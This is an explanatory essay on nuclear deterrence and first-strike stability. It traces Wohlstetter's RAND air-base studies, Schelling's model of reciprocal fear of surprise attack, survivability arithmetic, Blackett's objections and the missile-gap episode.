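# The delicate balance of terror: when vulnerable forces give rational rivals a reason to strike first

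## First strikes, retaliation and vulnerable forces

Nuclear deterrence means trying to prevent an attack by convincing a possible attacker that it would suffer terrible damage in return. In the 1950s, most Western commentators thought deterrence followed almost automatically once both the United States and the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons, a situation they called the balance of terror. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), the American strategist Albert Wohlstetter disputed this, because an enemy might destroy the weapons on the ground before they could be used to retaliate. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling asked whether two rational players could become victims of what they expect of each other. Their work offers a way to judge when two armed rivals have a reason to attack each other even though both would prefer peace.

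### Two rivals with bombers on open runways

In a simple example, two states, A and B, each have 100 bombers standing in the open on five airfields, and each would rather live in peace than fight even a war that it won. One well-placed bomb wrecks most of the aircraft on a field. If A attacks by surprise, a fraction of its bombers can destroy perhaps 80 of B's, and A then faces only 20 survivors, flying in disorder against alerted defences. If A waits and B attacks, A is left with 20. So even though A's leaders want nothing that B has, they have a reason to attack first, to avoid having their own bombers caught on the ground. B's leaders can work this out too, which gives them more cause to fear A, and A's leaders, knowing that, have more cause to fear B.

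A *first strike* is an attack meant to destroy an opponent's forces before the opponent can use them. A *second strike* is retaliation by the forces that survive a first strike. *Survivability* is the share of a force that could still retaliate after a surprise attack, and here it is 20 per cent for both states. *Counterforce* means attacking an opponent's weapons and command system rather than its cities. A state attacks *preemptively* because it believes the other side is about to strike, and *preventively* because it expects the other side to be stronger later. Exposed bombers make both kinds of attack more attractive, but a preemptive attack requires only a fear about the coming hours rather than the forecast about the coming years that a preventive attack requires.

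An example with invented numbers makes the reason precise. Peace is worth 1 to each side, and a war in which both attack at once is worth 0. A successful surprise attack is worth 0.6 to the attacker, worse than peace but better than simultaneous attack, and −0.6 to the victim. A *payoff table* lists what each side gets from every combination of choices, with A's score first in each cell.

| | B waits | B attacks |
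|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 1, 1 | −0.6, 0.6 |
| **A attacks** | 0.6, −0.6 | 0, 0 |

An *equilibrium* is a combination of choices in which neither side would gain by changing only its own. This table has two. If both wait, a side that attacked instead would drop from 1 to 0.6, so both go on waiting. If both attack, a side that waited instead would drop from 0 to −0.6, so both go on attacking. Peace can therefore last, provided each side is confident enough that the other will wait. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each player does better by betraying the other whatever the other does, so war would be all but inevitable.

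How confident they must be depends on the *expected value* of each choice, which is found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. If A's leaders put the chance of an attack by B at 10 per cent, waiting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−0.6) = 0.84 and attacking is worth 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.54, so they should wait. At 50 per cent, waiting is worth 0.2 and attacking 0.3, so attacking is the better choice, even though A's leaders still rank peace above every other outcome in the table.

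Suppose instead that both states hide or shelter their bombers, so that either could hit back almost as hard as it was hit. Striking first then gains a state little, say 0.1, and a state that is struck loses 0.1. At the same 50 per cent chance of attack, waiting is worth 0.45 and attacking 0.05. The leaders should therefore wait, although their preferences and their fear of attack have not changed.

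### The study of air bases

Strategists came to this problem through a practical question about airfields. In May 1951 Charles Hitch, head of economics at RAND, a research organisation working mainly for the US Air Force, asked Wohlstetter to study how the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the American nuclear bomber force, should base itself overseas. Wohlstetter was 37, had trained in mathematical logic and had worked for some years in factories and prefabricated housing. He at first took the study for a routine logistics problem, according to *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009), a collection of writings by him and his wife Roberta.

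The problem arose because SAC's main bomber, the B-47, could not fly from the United States to Soviet targets and back without refuelling. The plan for 1956 kept most of the force, including about 1,600 B-47s, on 30 American bases in peacetime. When war began, nearly all the medium bombers would move to about 70 overseas bases.

The final report, *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (R-266; Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954), compared four ways of getting the same bombers to the same targets. The bombers could operate from overseas bases near the Soviet Union, from overseas bases farther back, from the United States with refuelling by tanker aircraft, or from the United States with refuelling on the ground at overseas airfields. For each system, the team worked out the effect of four distances from the base: to the targets, to the best points of entry through Soviet defences,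 to the source of supplies, and to the places from which Soviet aircraft could attack it. The last distance undermined the existing plan, because a base close to its targets is also close to the enemy's bombers.

A small number of atomic bombs would destroy most of the force at overseas bases. Crews would have too little warning to fly their aircraft away, and five-sixths of the planned bases lay within 100 miles of the sea, where radar coverage was poor. A single 40-kiloton bomb, dropped with ordinary accuracy, would destroy or seriously damage at least 80 per cent of the aircraft exposed on most bases. Pulling back to intermediate bases made flights longer without making the bombers much safer, and that system ranked worst of the four.

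Bombers based in the United States were also vulnerable, because many of their bases were too near the edge of the radar network to count on adequate warning. Wohlstetter and colleagues estimated that, without such warning, a single mass raid using 120 bombs against the Strategic Air Command could destroy 75 to 85 per cent of its medium bombers. With adequate warning, the loss would be under 20 per cent, because crews could get their aircraft off the bases.

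Keeping the whole bomber force in the United States and refuelling it in the air would have been very expensive. Operating B-47s with tankers at a radius of 5,200 nautical miles would cost ten times as much as operating them at their unrefuelled radius of 1,750. A campaign with air refuelling would cost more than three times as much as one with refuelling on the ground. The team therefore recommended operating bases in the United States and brief refuelling stops at overseas airfields, lasting two or three hours where the field was close to enemy territory. This would protect the bombers mainly because they would seldom be on an overseas field when a bomb fell on it. Adding bases and parking aircraft farther apart also helped, but the Soviet Union could cancel those gains by building more bombs or bigger ones.

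All of this was projection, and the team admitted that nobody reliably knew what Soviet forces would be like in 1956. Their case is stronger because they compared the systems under attacks of different sizes. An improved version of the forward overseas system cost less than the air-refuelled one against an attack with 30 bombs, but about as much against 120. The performance of the ground-refuelled system changed little across the range. A planner who doubted every individual estimate of losses could still see that the forward system depended on the enemy staying weak.

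The Air Force accepted the argument, though accounts differ on when. Robert Zarate says it accepted the main conclusion in late 1953. Henry Rowen, an economist on the team, writes in the same volume by Zarate and Sokolski that by the end of 1955 the Air Force had begun to follow the recommendation to stop the elaborate overseas building programme and use the surviving foreign bases only for refuelling. The final text of R-266 already calls the old plan the "formerly programmed" system.

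In a 1968 letter that Zarate and Sokolski reprint, Wohlstetter said the bombers' vulnerability went unnoticed for years because nearly everyone thought of the atomic bomb as a weapon for destroying cities. In September 1944 a committee of scientists from the American bomb project compared nuclear rivals to two men with machine guns in a room 100 feet square, where the man who fires first can escape unhurt. In November 1945 the economist Jacob Viner doubted that surprise mattered much, asking what difference it would make if one country lost its cities at nine in the morning and the other at noon. Viner was right if the targets are cities, because the victim's bombers can still take off, but the machine-gun comparison fits better if the targets are the bombers themselves. Neither Viner nor the committee considered how to build a force that could survive such an attack. Air defence planners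 also overlooked the threat to the bombers. They had placed their radars mainly to protect the industrial north-east, while most SAC bases were in the South and West, some of them crowded with about 120 bombers and tankers.

### From protected bombers to stability

The general argument about deterrence grew out of the base study. In a follow-up report, RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956), Wohlstetter, Rowen and the economist Fred Hoffman examined Soviet attacks on SAC itself. The three coined the terms "first strike" and "second strike". They found that the United States could have more and better aircraft than the Soviet Union before an attack and still be relatively powerless after it. An enemy who could win only by striking first would have to try, so adding bombers to an unprotected force could even "invite his attack".

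The RAND team disagreed with people who thought the United States could make up for its vulnerable forces by preempting an attack. It argued that a democratic government needs time and wide consultation for such a decision, and would probably lose surprise. Even a preventive war would require protected bombers to deter the enemy from striking during the preparations.

Japan took a gamble of this kind in 1941. That November, an American army staff conference judged a Japanese attack improbable because it would be too risky for Japan. According to RAND, Japanese planners had been debating since April whether the odds of success at Pearl Harbor were 60 to 40 or 40 to 60. Most leaned toward the worse figure, but they went ahead. Admiral Osami Nagano, whom Zarate and Sokolski quote, compared Japan to a patient who faced either dangerous surgery or a gradual wasting away. In terms of the payoff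 table, Japan's leaders no longer valued waiting at anything close to 1. A government may choose an attack with poor prospects if the alternatives look worse.

Schelling was a Yale economist on sabbatical in London when he wrote his paper in early 1958. Wilson (2019), in *Keynes Goes Nuclear*, a history of the paper's origins, finds no evidence that he had seen the 1956 report. Wohlstetter had asked what a capable enemy could destroy, while Schelling asked whether two parties who both wanted to avoid war could grow more and more afraid of each other until one of them attacked. He compared them to a householder and an armed burglar who would both be happy for the burglar to leave, but might still shoot out of fear.

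He also gave strategists a more exact idea of *stability*. An equilibrium is stable if a disturbance dies away and unstable if it grows. Wilson illustrates the difference with a pencil balanced on its end, which any bump knocks over, and a curved dish, which wobbles and settles. Between nuclear rivals, the disturbance might be a false alarm or a crisis, and the balance is stable if it fades rather than leading to war. *First-strike stability*, more specifically, means that neither side gains enough from striking first to want to do so, even in a crisis.

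The two lines of work merged within the year. In May 1958, a month after a draft of Schelling's paper circulated at RAND, Wohlstetter was lecturing on the "stability" of the balance of terror, and in September he pencilled the words "stable equilibrium" into the typescript of his own essay. Schelling arrived at RAND that summer and adopted the distinction between first and second strikes. By December he was writing that the balance is stable when neither side can use a first strike to destroy the other's ability to strike back. Wilson concludes that Schelling took the concept of stability from the Keynesian economics he was trained in, and that other strategists then attached it to policies they already favoured.

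That seems right about Schelling's mathematics but a little too strong about the underlying idea. Two years before his paper, RAND had already described the possibility of protecting the bombers as "the most important element of stability in the military situation". Schelling added an account of how the fears interact.

### The claim

If a surprise attack would destroy most of an opponent's power to retaliate, and each side sees a large enough chance that the other will attack, striking first can be the best choice even for leaders who prefer peace, know the facts and reason correctly. Smarter leaders would not remove this incentive, because it comes from the state of the forces. It can arise even when only one side is vulnerable. If only B's bombers are exposed, A has something to gain by attacking, and B, knowing this, has a reason to use its bombers while it still has them. A side with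 this incentive will not necessarily attack. In a passage that Zarate and Sokolski quote, the RAND team denied in 1956 that SAC's weakness meant a Soviet attack was imminent, since that would depend on Soviet intentions and on the risks of the alternatives.

War can also start through misperception or breakdown. In April 1958 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, described a scenario in which American bombers take off on a false radar alarm, Soviet bombers take off too, and the two fleets meet over the Arctic, each concluding that the other has attacked. People in that scenario act on a false belief, while in others a device fails or a pilot acts without orders. Better radar and stricter discipline could prevent many such wars, but bombers would still be exposed, and leaders who put the chance of attack at 50 per cent may be right. The two dangers interact because each side can sensibly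 fear an accident on the other, and where the advantage of going first is large, a modest fear may be enough to justify a deliberate attack. Wilson reports that Schelling therefore saw accidental war as the problem that deterrence had to solve.

To determine whether two particular rivals have this incentive, an analyst has to answer five questions in order, because the later answers depend on the earlier ones.

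1. What share of each side's forces would survive a surprise attack and still be able to retaliate?
2. Given those losses, how much better is it to strike first than to be struck, and how likely must an enemy attack seem before attacking becomes the best choice?
3. How do warning systems and plans for a fast launch change the losses, and how do they change the chance of an attack by mistake?
4. Do governments that have such an incentive act on it, as far as theory and history can tell?
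5. Which changes to the forces would reduce the incentive most, at what cost, and with what new dangers?

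## Estimating what would survive a surprise attack

In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter set out how to estimate how much of a nuclear force would still reach its targets after a surprise attack. Believers in an automatic balance of terror often quoted the physicist Robert Oppenheimer's comparison of the superpowers to two scorpions in a bottle. Patrick Blackett, a British physicist who had advised his government on defence during the Second World War, asked how little the West would have to spend to keep global war abolished. Wohlstetter thought that the United States could keep deterring an attack through the 1960s only with constant work, and that at some moments it might fail.

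### Two mistakes in counting

The most common mistake is to count the weapons a country has before an attack instead of those that would survive it. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, the United States sped up its bomber and missile programmes to match or exceed Soviet forces. Wohlstetter thought this was the wrong measure, because one outdated atomic bomb dropped from an obsolete aircraft could destroy many supersonic jets and missiles on the ground. If a surprise attack would destroy 95 per cent of a force of 1,000 bombers, only 50 would survive, so that force is a weaker deterrent than 100 bombers that the enemy cannot find. Wohlstetter granted that matching the enemy's technology had some value for prestige and for reassuring allies.

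Wohlstetter's main point was that even a large number of nuclear weapons might not deter. PIR Center's *How Applicable Are the Cold War Era Nuclear Debates* (2024) misses this when it describes him as wanting as many as possible. He did favour bigger budgets. In *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959) proposed at least doubling the programme for Atlas, an early intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), but they wanted the missiles on separate, blast-resistant sites.

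Planners also go wrong by assuming that the enemy will attack in a way that suits the defender. Western writers tended to picture Soviet bombers crossing the Arctic together, straight through the American radar line, perhaps after days of visible troop movements. Wohlstetter called such plans "Western-preferred Soviet strategies", since a sensible Soviet planner would look for the attack that gave the least warning. He found the same wishful thinking in Soviet exercises described in the military newspaper *Red Star*, where usually only the attacking side used atomic weapons.

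An attacker can be less uncertain than the defender about the outcome of a surprise attack, because it knows more about its own missiles, can study the defences for years, and picks the day. Some commentators still took comfort in the general uncertainty. Wohlstetter recalled that Sir Robert Brooke-Popham, the British commander in the Far East, told the press on 3 December 1941 that there was a "reassuring state of uncertainty in Japan", less than a week before Japan attacked.

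### From ten bombers to a thousand silos

Wohlstetter argued that a force of ten bombers would probably never deliver its bombs after a surprise attack. He was answering the journalist Richard Rovere, who thought deterrence was automatic. Rovere wrote that even if the Soviet Union had 10,000 warheads with a missile for each, and the United States only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, aggression would still appeal only to a madman. Ten hydrogen bombs on ten cities would be terrible, but the bombers would first have to survive. If they stood at ten separate points, in shelters that only a bomb whose crater reached them could destroy, each would still have about one chance in a million of surviving the attack aimed at it, even allowing for missiles that fail or miss.

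He did not print the working, but it is easy to find numbers that give this result. If one missile has a 75 per cent chance of destroying a shelter, the bomber has a 25 per cent chance of surviving that missile. To survive ten missiles it has to be lucky ten times running:

0.25 × 0.25 × … (ten times) = 0.25¹⁰ ≈ 0.00000095

That is about one in a million. Firing ten missiles at each of ten shelters would take 100 missiles, or 1 per cent of the force Rovere gave the attacker.

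This multiplication assumes that the ten shots are independent, but some errors affect all of them. If the attacker has the wrong location for a shelter, for example, all ten missiles will miss. A 5 per cent chance of that error gives the bomber about a 5 per cent chance of surviving, some fifty thousand times higher than the multiplication gives. More missiles make up for random failures, but not for an error they all share. Wohlstetter was still right that ten bombers at known points are a poor deterrent, but "one in a million" is much too precise for a real attack.

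The chance that one warhead destroys one protected target depends mainly on accuracy. Analysts measure accuracy by the *circular error probable* (CEP), the distance from the aiming point within which half of the warheads land. If a working warhead can destroy the target from up to a distance R away, a standard approximation for its chance of doing so is 1 − 0.5ᵏ, where k = (R/CEP)². When R and the CEP are equal, the warhead destroys its target half the time. Halving the CEP raises the chance to 94 per cent. Without that gain in accuracy, a warhead would need eight times the explosive power to reach the same chance, because R grows only with the cube root of the power.

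Several confident claims that a surprise attack was impossible depended on these kill chances. The French general Pierre Gallois argued that destroying 400 underground launch sites would take between 5,000 and 25,000 missiles, which he thought more or less out of the question. To leave only one site standing on average, each missile would need a kill chance of about 38 per cent if 5,000 were fired, or 9 per cent if 25,000 were fired. At 80 per cent, 1,600 missiles would be enough. Wohlstetter complained that Gallois had left out the missiles' accuracy, power and reliability, which determine how many are needed. The columnist Joseph Alsop mistakenly thought that an attacker would have to hit 400 American bomber bases in the NATO countries alone, more than ten times the real number.

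If N targets are each attacked by n warheads, and each warhead has a chance p of destroying its target, an average of N × (1 − p)ⁿ targets survive. For example, an attacker might aim two warheads, each with an 80 per cent kill chance, at every one of 1,000 missiles in *silos*, which are underground launchers built to resist blast. Each silo would have a 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 chance of surviving, so an average of 40 missiles would remain. A third warhead for every silo would reduce that to 8, but the attacker would use another 1,000 warheads to destroy 32 more missiles.

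If every missile carries one warhead, this attack uses 2,000 missiles to destroy 960. If two rivals have 1,000 such missiles each, neither can carry it out. A rival that fired all its missiles, one at each silo, would destroy 800 and have none left, while its victim would have 200. In the 1970s both superpowers fitted missiles with *multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles* (MIRVs), warheads that can each strike a separate target. With ten warheads on each missile, 200 missiles can carry out the attack, leaving the attacker with 800 missiles and the victim with 40. Each missile in a silo is also a more valuable target, since two warheads will probably destroy ten. By about 1980 some American analysts feared that Soviet MIRVed missiles could destroy much of the American missile force on the ground.

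Wohlstetter made a similar comparison of costs. A squadron of heavy bombers, with its tankers and equipment, cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years. If it was unprotected, one enemy missile costing about $16 million could destroy it. Even allowing for missiles that fail or miss, he estimated that the cost ratio favoured the attacker by at least ten to one. Each extra base also cost the defender far more than the extra weapon needed to destroy it.

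### Six hurdles

Surviving the attack is one of six hurdles that Wohlstetter said a retaliatory force must clear. He assessed the main American weapons on each, and none was best on all six.

In peacetime, a force has to run for years within a budget, without serious accidents or false alarms. According to public figures, American bombers flew an average of 31 hours a month, or about 4 per cent of the time, and some of those flights carried no bombs. The Air Force hoped to reach 6 per cent, though many people believed that a third of the bombers were already in the air and ready to fight at all times. Keeping a third of them aloft would have been extremely expensive with aircraft designed for speed and range. Cost also affects fighting power, because a safe but very expensive force will be small, and a small force does badly against enemy defences. Missiles moved around European roads by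 truck might be hard to hit, but allied governments would worry about accidents.

Bombers kept ready for take-off deep inside a radar network look safe against enemy bombers, but they are much less safe against ICBMs and not safe at all against missiles fired from the sea. Wohlstetter thought two weapons then in development had a better chance of surviving. Minuteman, a solid-fuelled ICBM, could stand ready in scattered shelters, and Polaris missiles would be carried by submarines that were hard to find.

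Wohlstetter thought much less of Thor and Jupiter, the intermediate-range missiles that the United States was about to place in Europe. They would be so close to the Soviet Union that it could hit them with perhaps 50 to 100 times the explosive power it could send across the Atlantic, and with more than twice the accuracy. They burned liquid oxygen, which could not stay in the missile for long, so crews could not launch them immediately. According to press reports, the sites would also lack bomb-resistant shelters.

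Forces that survive an attack can retaliate only if someone with authority learns of the attack, decides to respond and gets the order through. Polaris submarines and airborne bombers might not receive the order, because the enemy could jam long-range radio and destroy the stations that transmit it. Leaders would want much clearer evidence of an attack before firing Thor or Jupiter missiles than before sending off bombers, because they could call bombers back but could not reliably recall a missile. Where two governments shared control of the missiles, both would have to agree to fire.

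Wohlstetter and Rowen later described this as one of the hardest parts of the problem. Weapons can be moved, but few people can act as president. They calculated that keeping the president or a substitute in the air at all times would take about ten people, each flying 73 hours a month. Communications were vulnerable too. In February 1959 five transatlantic cables were cut, presumably by a Soviet fishing trawler, and the cable routes were on charts that anyone could buy.

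Most American bombers would still depend on stops at overseas bases in the early 1960s. Wohlstetter preferred that they stop on the way home, because losing a base then could not prevent the first retaliatory mission. Atlas and Polaris missiles did not need overseas bases to reach their targets. Thor and Jupiter missiles had shorter ranges and had to be based closer to their targets, where they were easy to destroy.

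The forces that survived a surprise attack would still have to penetrate defences already on alert, and they would arrive in small, disorganised groups. Designers had made the Minuteman and Polaris missiles small so that they would be easy to move or scatter, which left less room for decoys and jammers. Wohlstetter and Rowen thought an effective Soviet missile defence might be feasible by 1962 or 1963, but the Soviet Union did not have one by then.

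**Destroying the target.** Five half-megaton weapons that landed within about two miles of their aiming points might kill half the people in a city of 900,000 if nobody had shelter. If everyone had a shelter that could withstand 100 pounds per square inch of pressure, killing half would take about 60 weapons. Deep rock shelters could raise the number above 1,000. Such protection would reduce the effectiveness of Minuteman and Polaris the most, because they have small warheads and modest accuracy.

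### Multiplying the losses

Because a weapon has to clear every hurdle, the chances multiply. The table follows an imaginary force of 1,000 weapons, with invented probabilities.

| Hurdle | Share that gets over it | Weapons left |
|---|---|---|
| Ready on an ordinary day | 80% | 800 |
| Survives the attack | 10% | 80 |
| Receives the order to fire | 70% | 56 |
| Reaches enemy territory | 80% | 45 |
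| Gets through the defences | 50% | 22 |
| Destroys its target | 70% | 16 |

The force of 1,000 weapons is reduced to a retaliatory strike of 16, though only the second figure in the table is especially bad. Even a force with an 80 per cent chance at each of the six hurdles would lose about three-quarters of its weapons, because 0.8⁶ is 0.26.

The table also helps in choosing what to fix. Doubling the force to 2,000 raises the reply to 31, if the enemy does not add weapons. Raising survival from 10 to 80 per cent increases the reply to 125 with no new weapons. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Myth of Overkill* used the same kind of calculation against critics who said that the United States could destroy every Soviet target many times over. If an attack hits 90 per cent of the force and only 30 per cent of the rest works, 3 per cent of the force is left, before counting losses to the enemy's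 defences.

Averages can mislead. A 70 per cent chance at the third hurdle might mean that each weapon separately has a 30 per cent chance of missing the order, or that there is a 30 per cent chance that the command system fails and nothing is fired. In the second case, the reply is either about 22 or zero, never close to 16, and an attacker would have to be ready for 22. The hurdles also affect each other. If fewer weapons survive, the defences can concentrate on them, so a smaller share will get through.

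Wohlstetter and Rowen applied this sort of analysis to the forces that the United States planned to have in 1962. They concluded that the ICBMs that American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have could destroy over 97 per cent of the bombers on ground alert and over 90 per cent of the American missiles. Soviet deaths in the retaliation might stay well below 20 million, and with good air and civil defences below 10 million. An improved programme of sheltered missiles, some sheltered bombers and command posts deep underground would cost an extra $2 billion to $2.5 billion a year and might let 80 per cent of the force survive the same attack. The planned force already provided some evidence that such protection works, since the enemy would probably need more missiles to destroy its fewer than 200 ICBMs, some of them sheltered, than its almost 2,000 aircraft.

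### When attack could be the "sensible choice"

An analyst who has estimated the reply must still judge whether it is large enough to deter. Wohlstetter argued that no fixed amount of damage always deters, because leaders compare the risk of attacking with the risk of holding back. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and had recovered. He thought it plausible that Soviet leaders might one day be confident of keeping their losses from an American reply well under that number. Ordinarily they would have no reason to accept such losses. But he wrote that a surprise attack could be "the sensible choice for them", and from their point of view the smaller risk, if they faced disastrous defeat in a smaller war, a revolt spreading through eastern Europe towards Russia, or what looked like preparations for an American attack.

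Wohlstetter and Rowen put numbers on this comparison. Advocates of *minimum deterrence*, the view that a small retaliatory force is enough, generally thought that the prospect of about 10 million Soviet dead would deter an attack. Wohlstetter and Rowen imagined Soviet leaders who thought the United States was very likely about to strike first and kill 150 million people. Those leaders might prefer to attack and lose 10 million. To deter them even then, the United States had to make it nearly certain that its reply would kill many times 10 million.

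Thor and Jupiter missiles, based close to the Soviet Union, probably could not retaliate after a Soviet attack, but they could do great damage in an American attack if Soviet forces were poorly protected. Wohlstetter warned that Soviet leaders might take such missiles as a sign that the United States meant to strike first. A weapon that threatens the other side but would be useless after an attack gives that side two reasons to attack it early. Wohlstetter wrote that if each side could disarm the other, waiting would be the riskiest choice, as in a gun duel in a Western.

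### Blackett's objection

Blackett answered in 1961 in the magazine *Encounter*. Basrur (2014), in *Nuclear Deterrence*, reconstructs the debate from the two men's writings. Blackett had helped to found operational research, the scientific study of military operations, and his experience had made him distrust this kind of calculation. He thought even a clever theoretical model seldom resembled a real operation closely enough to justify confidence in its results.

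He doubted that an attacker could achieve surprise. It would have to fire a very large number of missiles at almost the same moment, at targets whose exact positions it knew, and it would probably prepare its own population for retaliation. It could not count on hiding all this from the other side. He also drew the opposite conclusion from Wohlstetter's example of wartime losses, arguing that a country that has lost 20 million people in one war is very unlikely to take any avoidable risk of losing that many again.

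His main argument, as Basrur (2014) summarises it in *Deterrence, Second Strike and Credibility*, was that even a first strike that was 90 per cent successful would leave the victim able to kill millions, and that no attacker could be sure of doing better. The victim can therefore deter an attack without being certain of hitting back, as long as the attacker cannot be certain of escaping retaliation. In a passage quoted in *Nuclear Deterrence by Bluff* (1962), Blackett said that Wohlstetter and others had produced no convincing evidence that the Soviet Union could achieve the "near 100 per cent effective first strike" that a sane attack would require.

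The silo arithmetic supports him on this point. Suppose an attacker aims two warheads at each of 1,000 silos and expects each warhead to have an 80 per cent chance of destroying its silo. If the true figure is 60 per cent, 160 missiles survive instead of the expected 40. Nobody has ever carried out a large missile attack to test such estimates, so an error of that size is quite possible, and leaders who relied on one would be risking their country.

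Blackett and Wohlstetter disagreed less about the facts than they seemed to. In the table above, 90 per cent of the ready weapons are lost in the attack and 22 get through the defences. Wohlstetter estimated that five half-megaton weapons would kill half the people in an unsheltered city of 900,000. At that rate, 22 would kill about 2 million, so Blackett's "millions" and Wohlstetter's small retaliation can describe the same result. They disagreed about whether that result would stop a government from attacking. Blackett seems clearly right about a government that can stay at peace without losing much. But Wohlstetter's argument is about a government that believes it is about to be attacked anyway. Blackett's point that nobody takes an avoidable risk does not help much if the leaders no longer think they can avoid it.

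Basrur reviews confrontations between five pairs of nuclear rivals and concludes that the record supports Blackett, because states with far larger arsenals repeatedly held back from attacking weaker ones. This is evidence against the idea that deterrence always requires assured and massive retaliation, though it is weaker evidence about how leaders would act if they expected an attack within hours.

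### The missile gap

The calculations for the early 1960s depended on how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union would have. In May 1958 Alsop called the aggressor's problem "astronomically difficult", but he soon changed his mind. That July he published figures, based on American intelligence estimates, projecting 1,000 Soviet ICBMs in 1961 against 70 American ones. *The Growing Missile Gap* repeats these figures. Official projections were lower but still alarming. In 1959 American intelligence expected 140 to 200 Soviet ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961.

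The true number of Soviet missiles was far smaller. According to Day's *Of myths and missiles*, the first successful flight of the Corona spy satellite in August 1960 reduced the uncertainty, and a flight in late 1961 showed that there was no hidden missile force in the unexplored parts of Siberia. In *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (September 1961), the CIA and the other American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 launchers able to reach the United States. They judged this force a grave danger to some American cities but "only a limited threat" to US-based nuclear forces. Air Force intelligence dissented, estimating about 50 launchers. John F. Kennedy had warned before his election that the United States was losing the missile race. In a secretly recorded Oval Office conversation, reproduced in JFK Library's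 *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told him that the missile gap had been a myth that did great harm.

This finding refutes the forecast that Soviet missiles could nearly wipe out the American bombers by 1962. By the same arithmetic, the corrected number of 25 missiles, each with a 75 per cent chance of destroying a base, would destroy 19 bases at most. Even if there were only the 30 home bases in the old 1956 plan, more than a third of them would survive. Soviet bombers and submarines added to the danger, but they could not launch a large missile attack without warning.

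An enemy with enough missiles could still have destroyed bombers on unprotected airfields, so the finding does not refute the method. The forecasters had wrongly assumed that the Soviet Union would build as many missiles as it could. The agencies thought that it had deliberately built few of its first ICBMs, which were too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers, while it developed a better one. They expected it to have 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963.

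That mistake does count against the way Wohlstetter and Rowen used the method. They tested American forces against whatever the Soviet Union could feasibly build, as well as against what intelligence expected. This is a good way to find weak points but a poor guide to how likely an attack is, because a careful analyst can nearly always think of something worse that the enemy might build. Blackett had trouble with secret facts too. In a 1956 book, he called it unlikely that anyone had made a hydrogen bomb small enough for an ICBM, and two years later Wohlstetter pointed out that this judgment had invalidated his calculations.

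With the numbers of September 1961, the same procedure gives a more worrying result for the Soviet Union. Its ICBMs stood on unprotected sites. If two warheads were aimed at each of 25 launchers, and each warhead had an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target, one launcher would survive on average. But the figure of 25 included an allowance for launchers that the Americans had not found and so could not target. The Soviet Union also had an estimated 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of Europe. An American president could not have been sure of escaping retaliation, but Soviet leaders had good reason to fear that he might still strike first.

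## Working out when fear makes attack the best choice

In 1961 Soviet leaders could reasonably fear an American first strike, but fear alone did not make attacking their best choice. Whether a government should strike first depends on how likely the enemy's attack seems and how much the government would gain by going first. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, used a model from his 1958 paper to work out how likely an enemy attack must seem before striking first is the best choice.

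### The householder and the burglar

Schelling had compared nuclear rivals to a householder and a burglar, both armed, who would each rather not shoot. The burglar may still think that the householder is about to shoot, that the householder thinks the burglar is about to shoot, and so on without end, and each step looks like another reason to fire first.

To test whether such reasoning could turn a weak temptation into an attack, Schelling first tried giving each step its own probability. He assigned one to the chance that the burglar wants to shoot, another to the chance that the burglar thinks the householder wants to, another to the chance that the burglar thinks the householder thinks he wants to, and so on. Three steps at 10 per cent each would combine to 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 27 per cent. Schelling gave this up because each probability was a fresh guess, so the total depended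 on how long a player could keep guessing. He needed a model in which each side's fear followed from what the other side had reason to do.

### The threshold

The model has the same form as the opening bomber example, with a variable in place of the invented number. Peace is worth 1 to each side, and a simultaneous attack is worth 0. A successful surprise attack is worth *h*, the *first-strike advantage*, to the attacker and −*h* to the victim.

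| | B waits | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 1, 1 | −h, h |
| **A attacks** | h, −h | 0, 0 |

These numbers measure how leaders would choose between gambles. If h is 0.9, A's leaders would be equally happy with a successful surprise attack or a lottery with a 90 per cent chance of peace and a 10 per cent chance of simultaneous attack. A high h doesn't necessarily mean that they want war. Suppose that they care only about how many of their own people die, and that a successful surprise attack would kill 10 million of them and a simultaneous attack 100 million. The surprise attack is then nine-tenths of the way from simultaneous attack to peace, so h is 0.9. If the simultaneous attack would kill a billion instead, h rises to 0.99, because a successful surprise attack looks better when the war it is compared with is worse.

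The other quantity is *P*, the *background risk of attack*, which is the chance that the other side attacks although it should prefer peace. Schelling assumed that both sides know h and each other's P, and know that they both know. If A's leaders expect B to attack only with this background probability, their two choices are worth:

- waiting: (1 − P) × 1 + P × (−h) = 1 − P − Ph
- attacking: (1 − P) × h + P × 0 = h − Ph

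The term Ph appears in both lines and cancels, so waiting is better when 1 − P is greater than h, or

P < 1 − h.

In the bomber example h was 0.6, which gives a threshold of 40 per cent. A's leaders should therefore have waited when they put the risk at 10 per cent and attacked when they put it at 50.

| First-strike advantage (h) | Waiting is best while P is below |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 10% |
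| 0.99 | 1% |

At h = 0.9 and a 5 per cent risk of attack, waiting is the better choice, worth 0.905 compared with 0.855 for attacking. If the risk rises to 20 per cent, attacking is better, at 0.72 compared with 0.62. With h at 0.99, attacking is already better at a 2 per cent risk, but only by 0.01. So when h is high, a small mistake in estimating h or the risk can reverse the decision.

The rule is this tidy only because the victim loses exactly what the attacker gains. Schelling also gave a general version, which compares the odds of an enemy attack with the costs of two mistakes. If a surprise attack costs the victim s instead of h, waiting is best while

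P / (1 − P) < (1 − h) / s.

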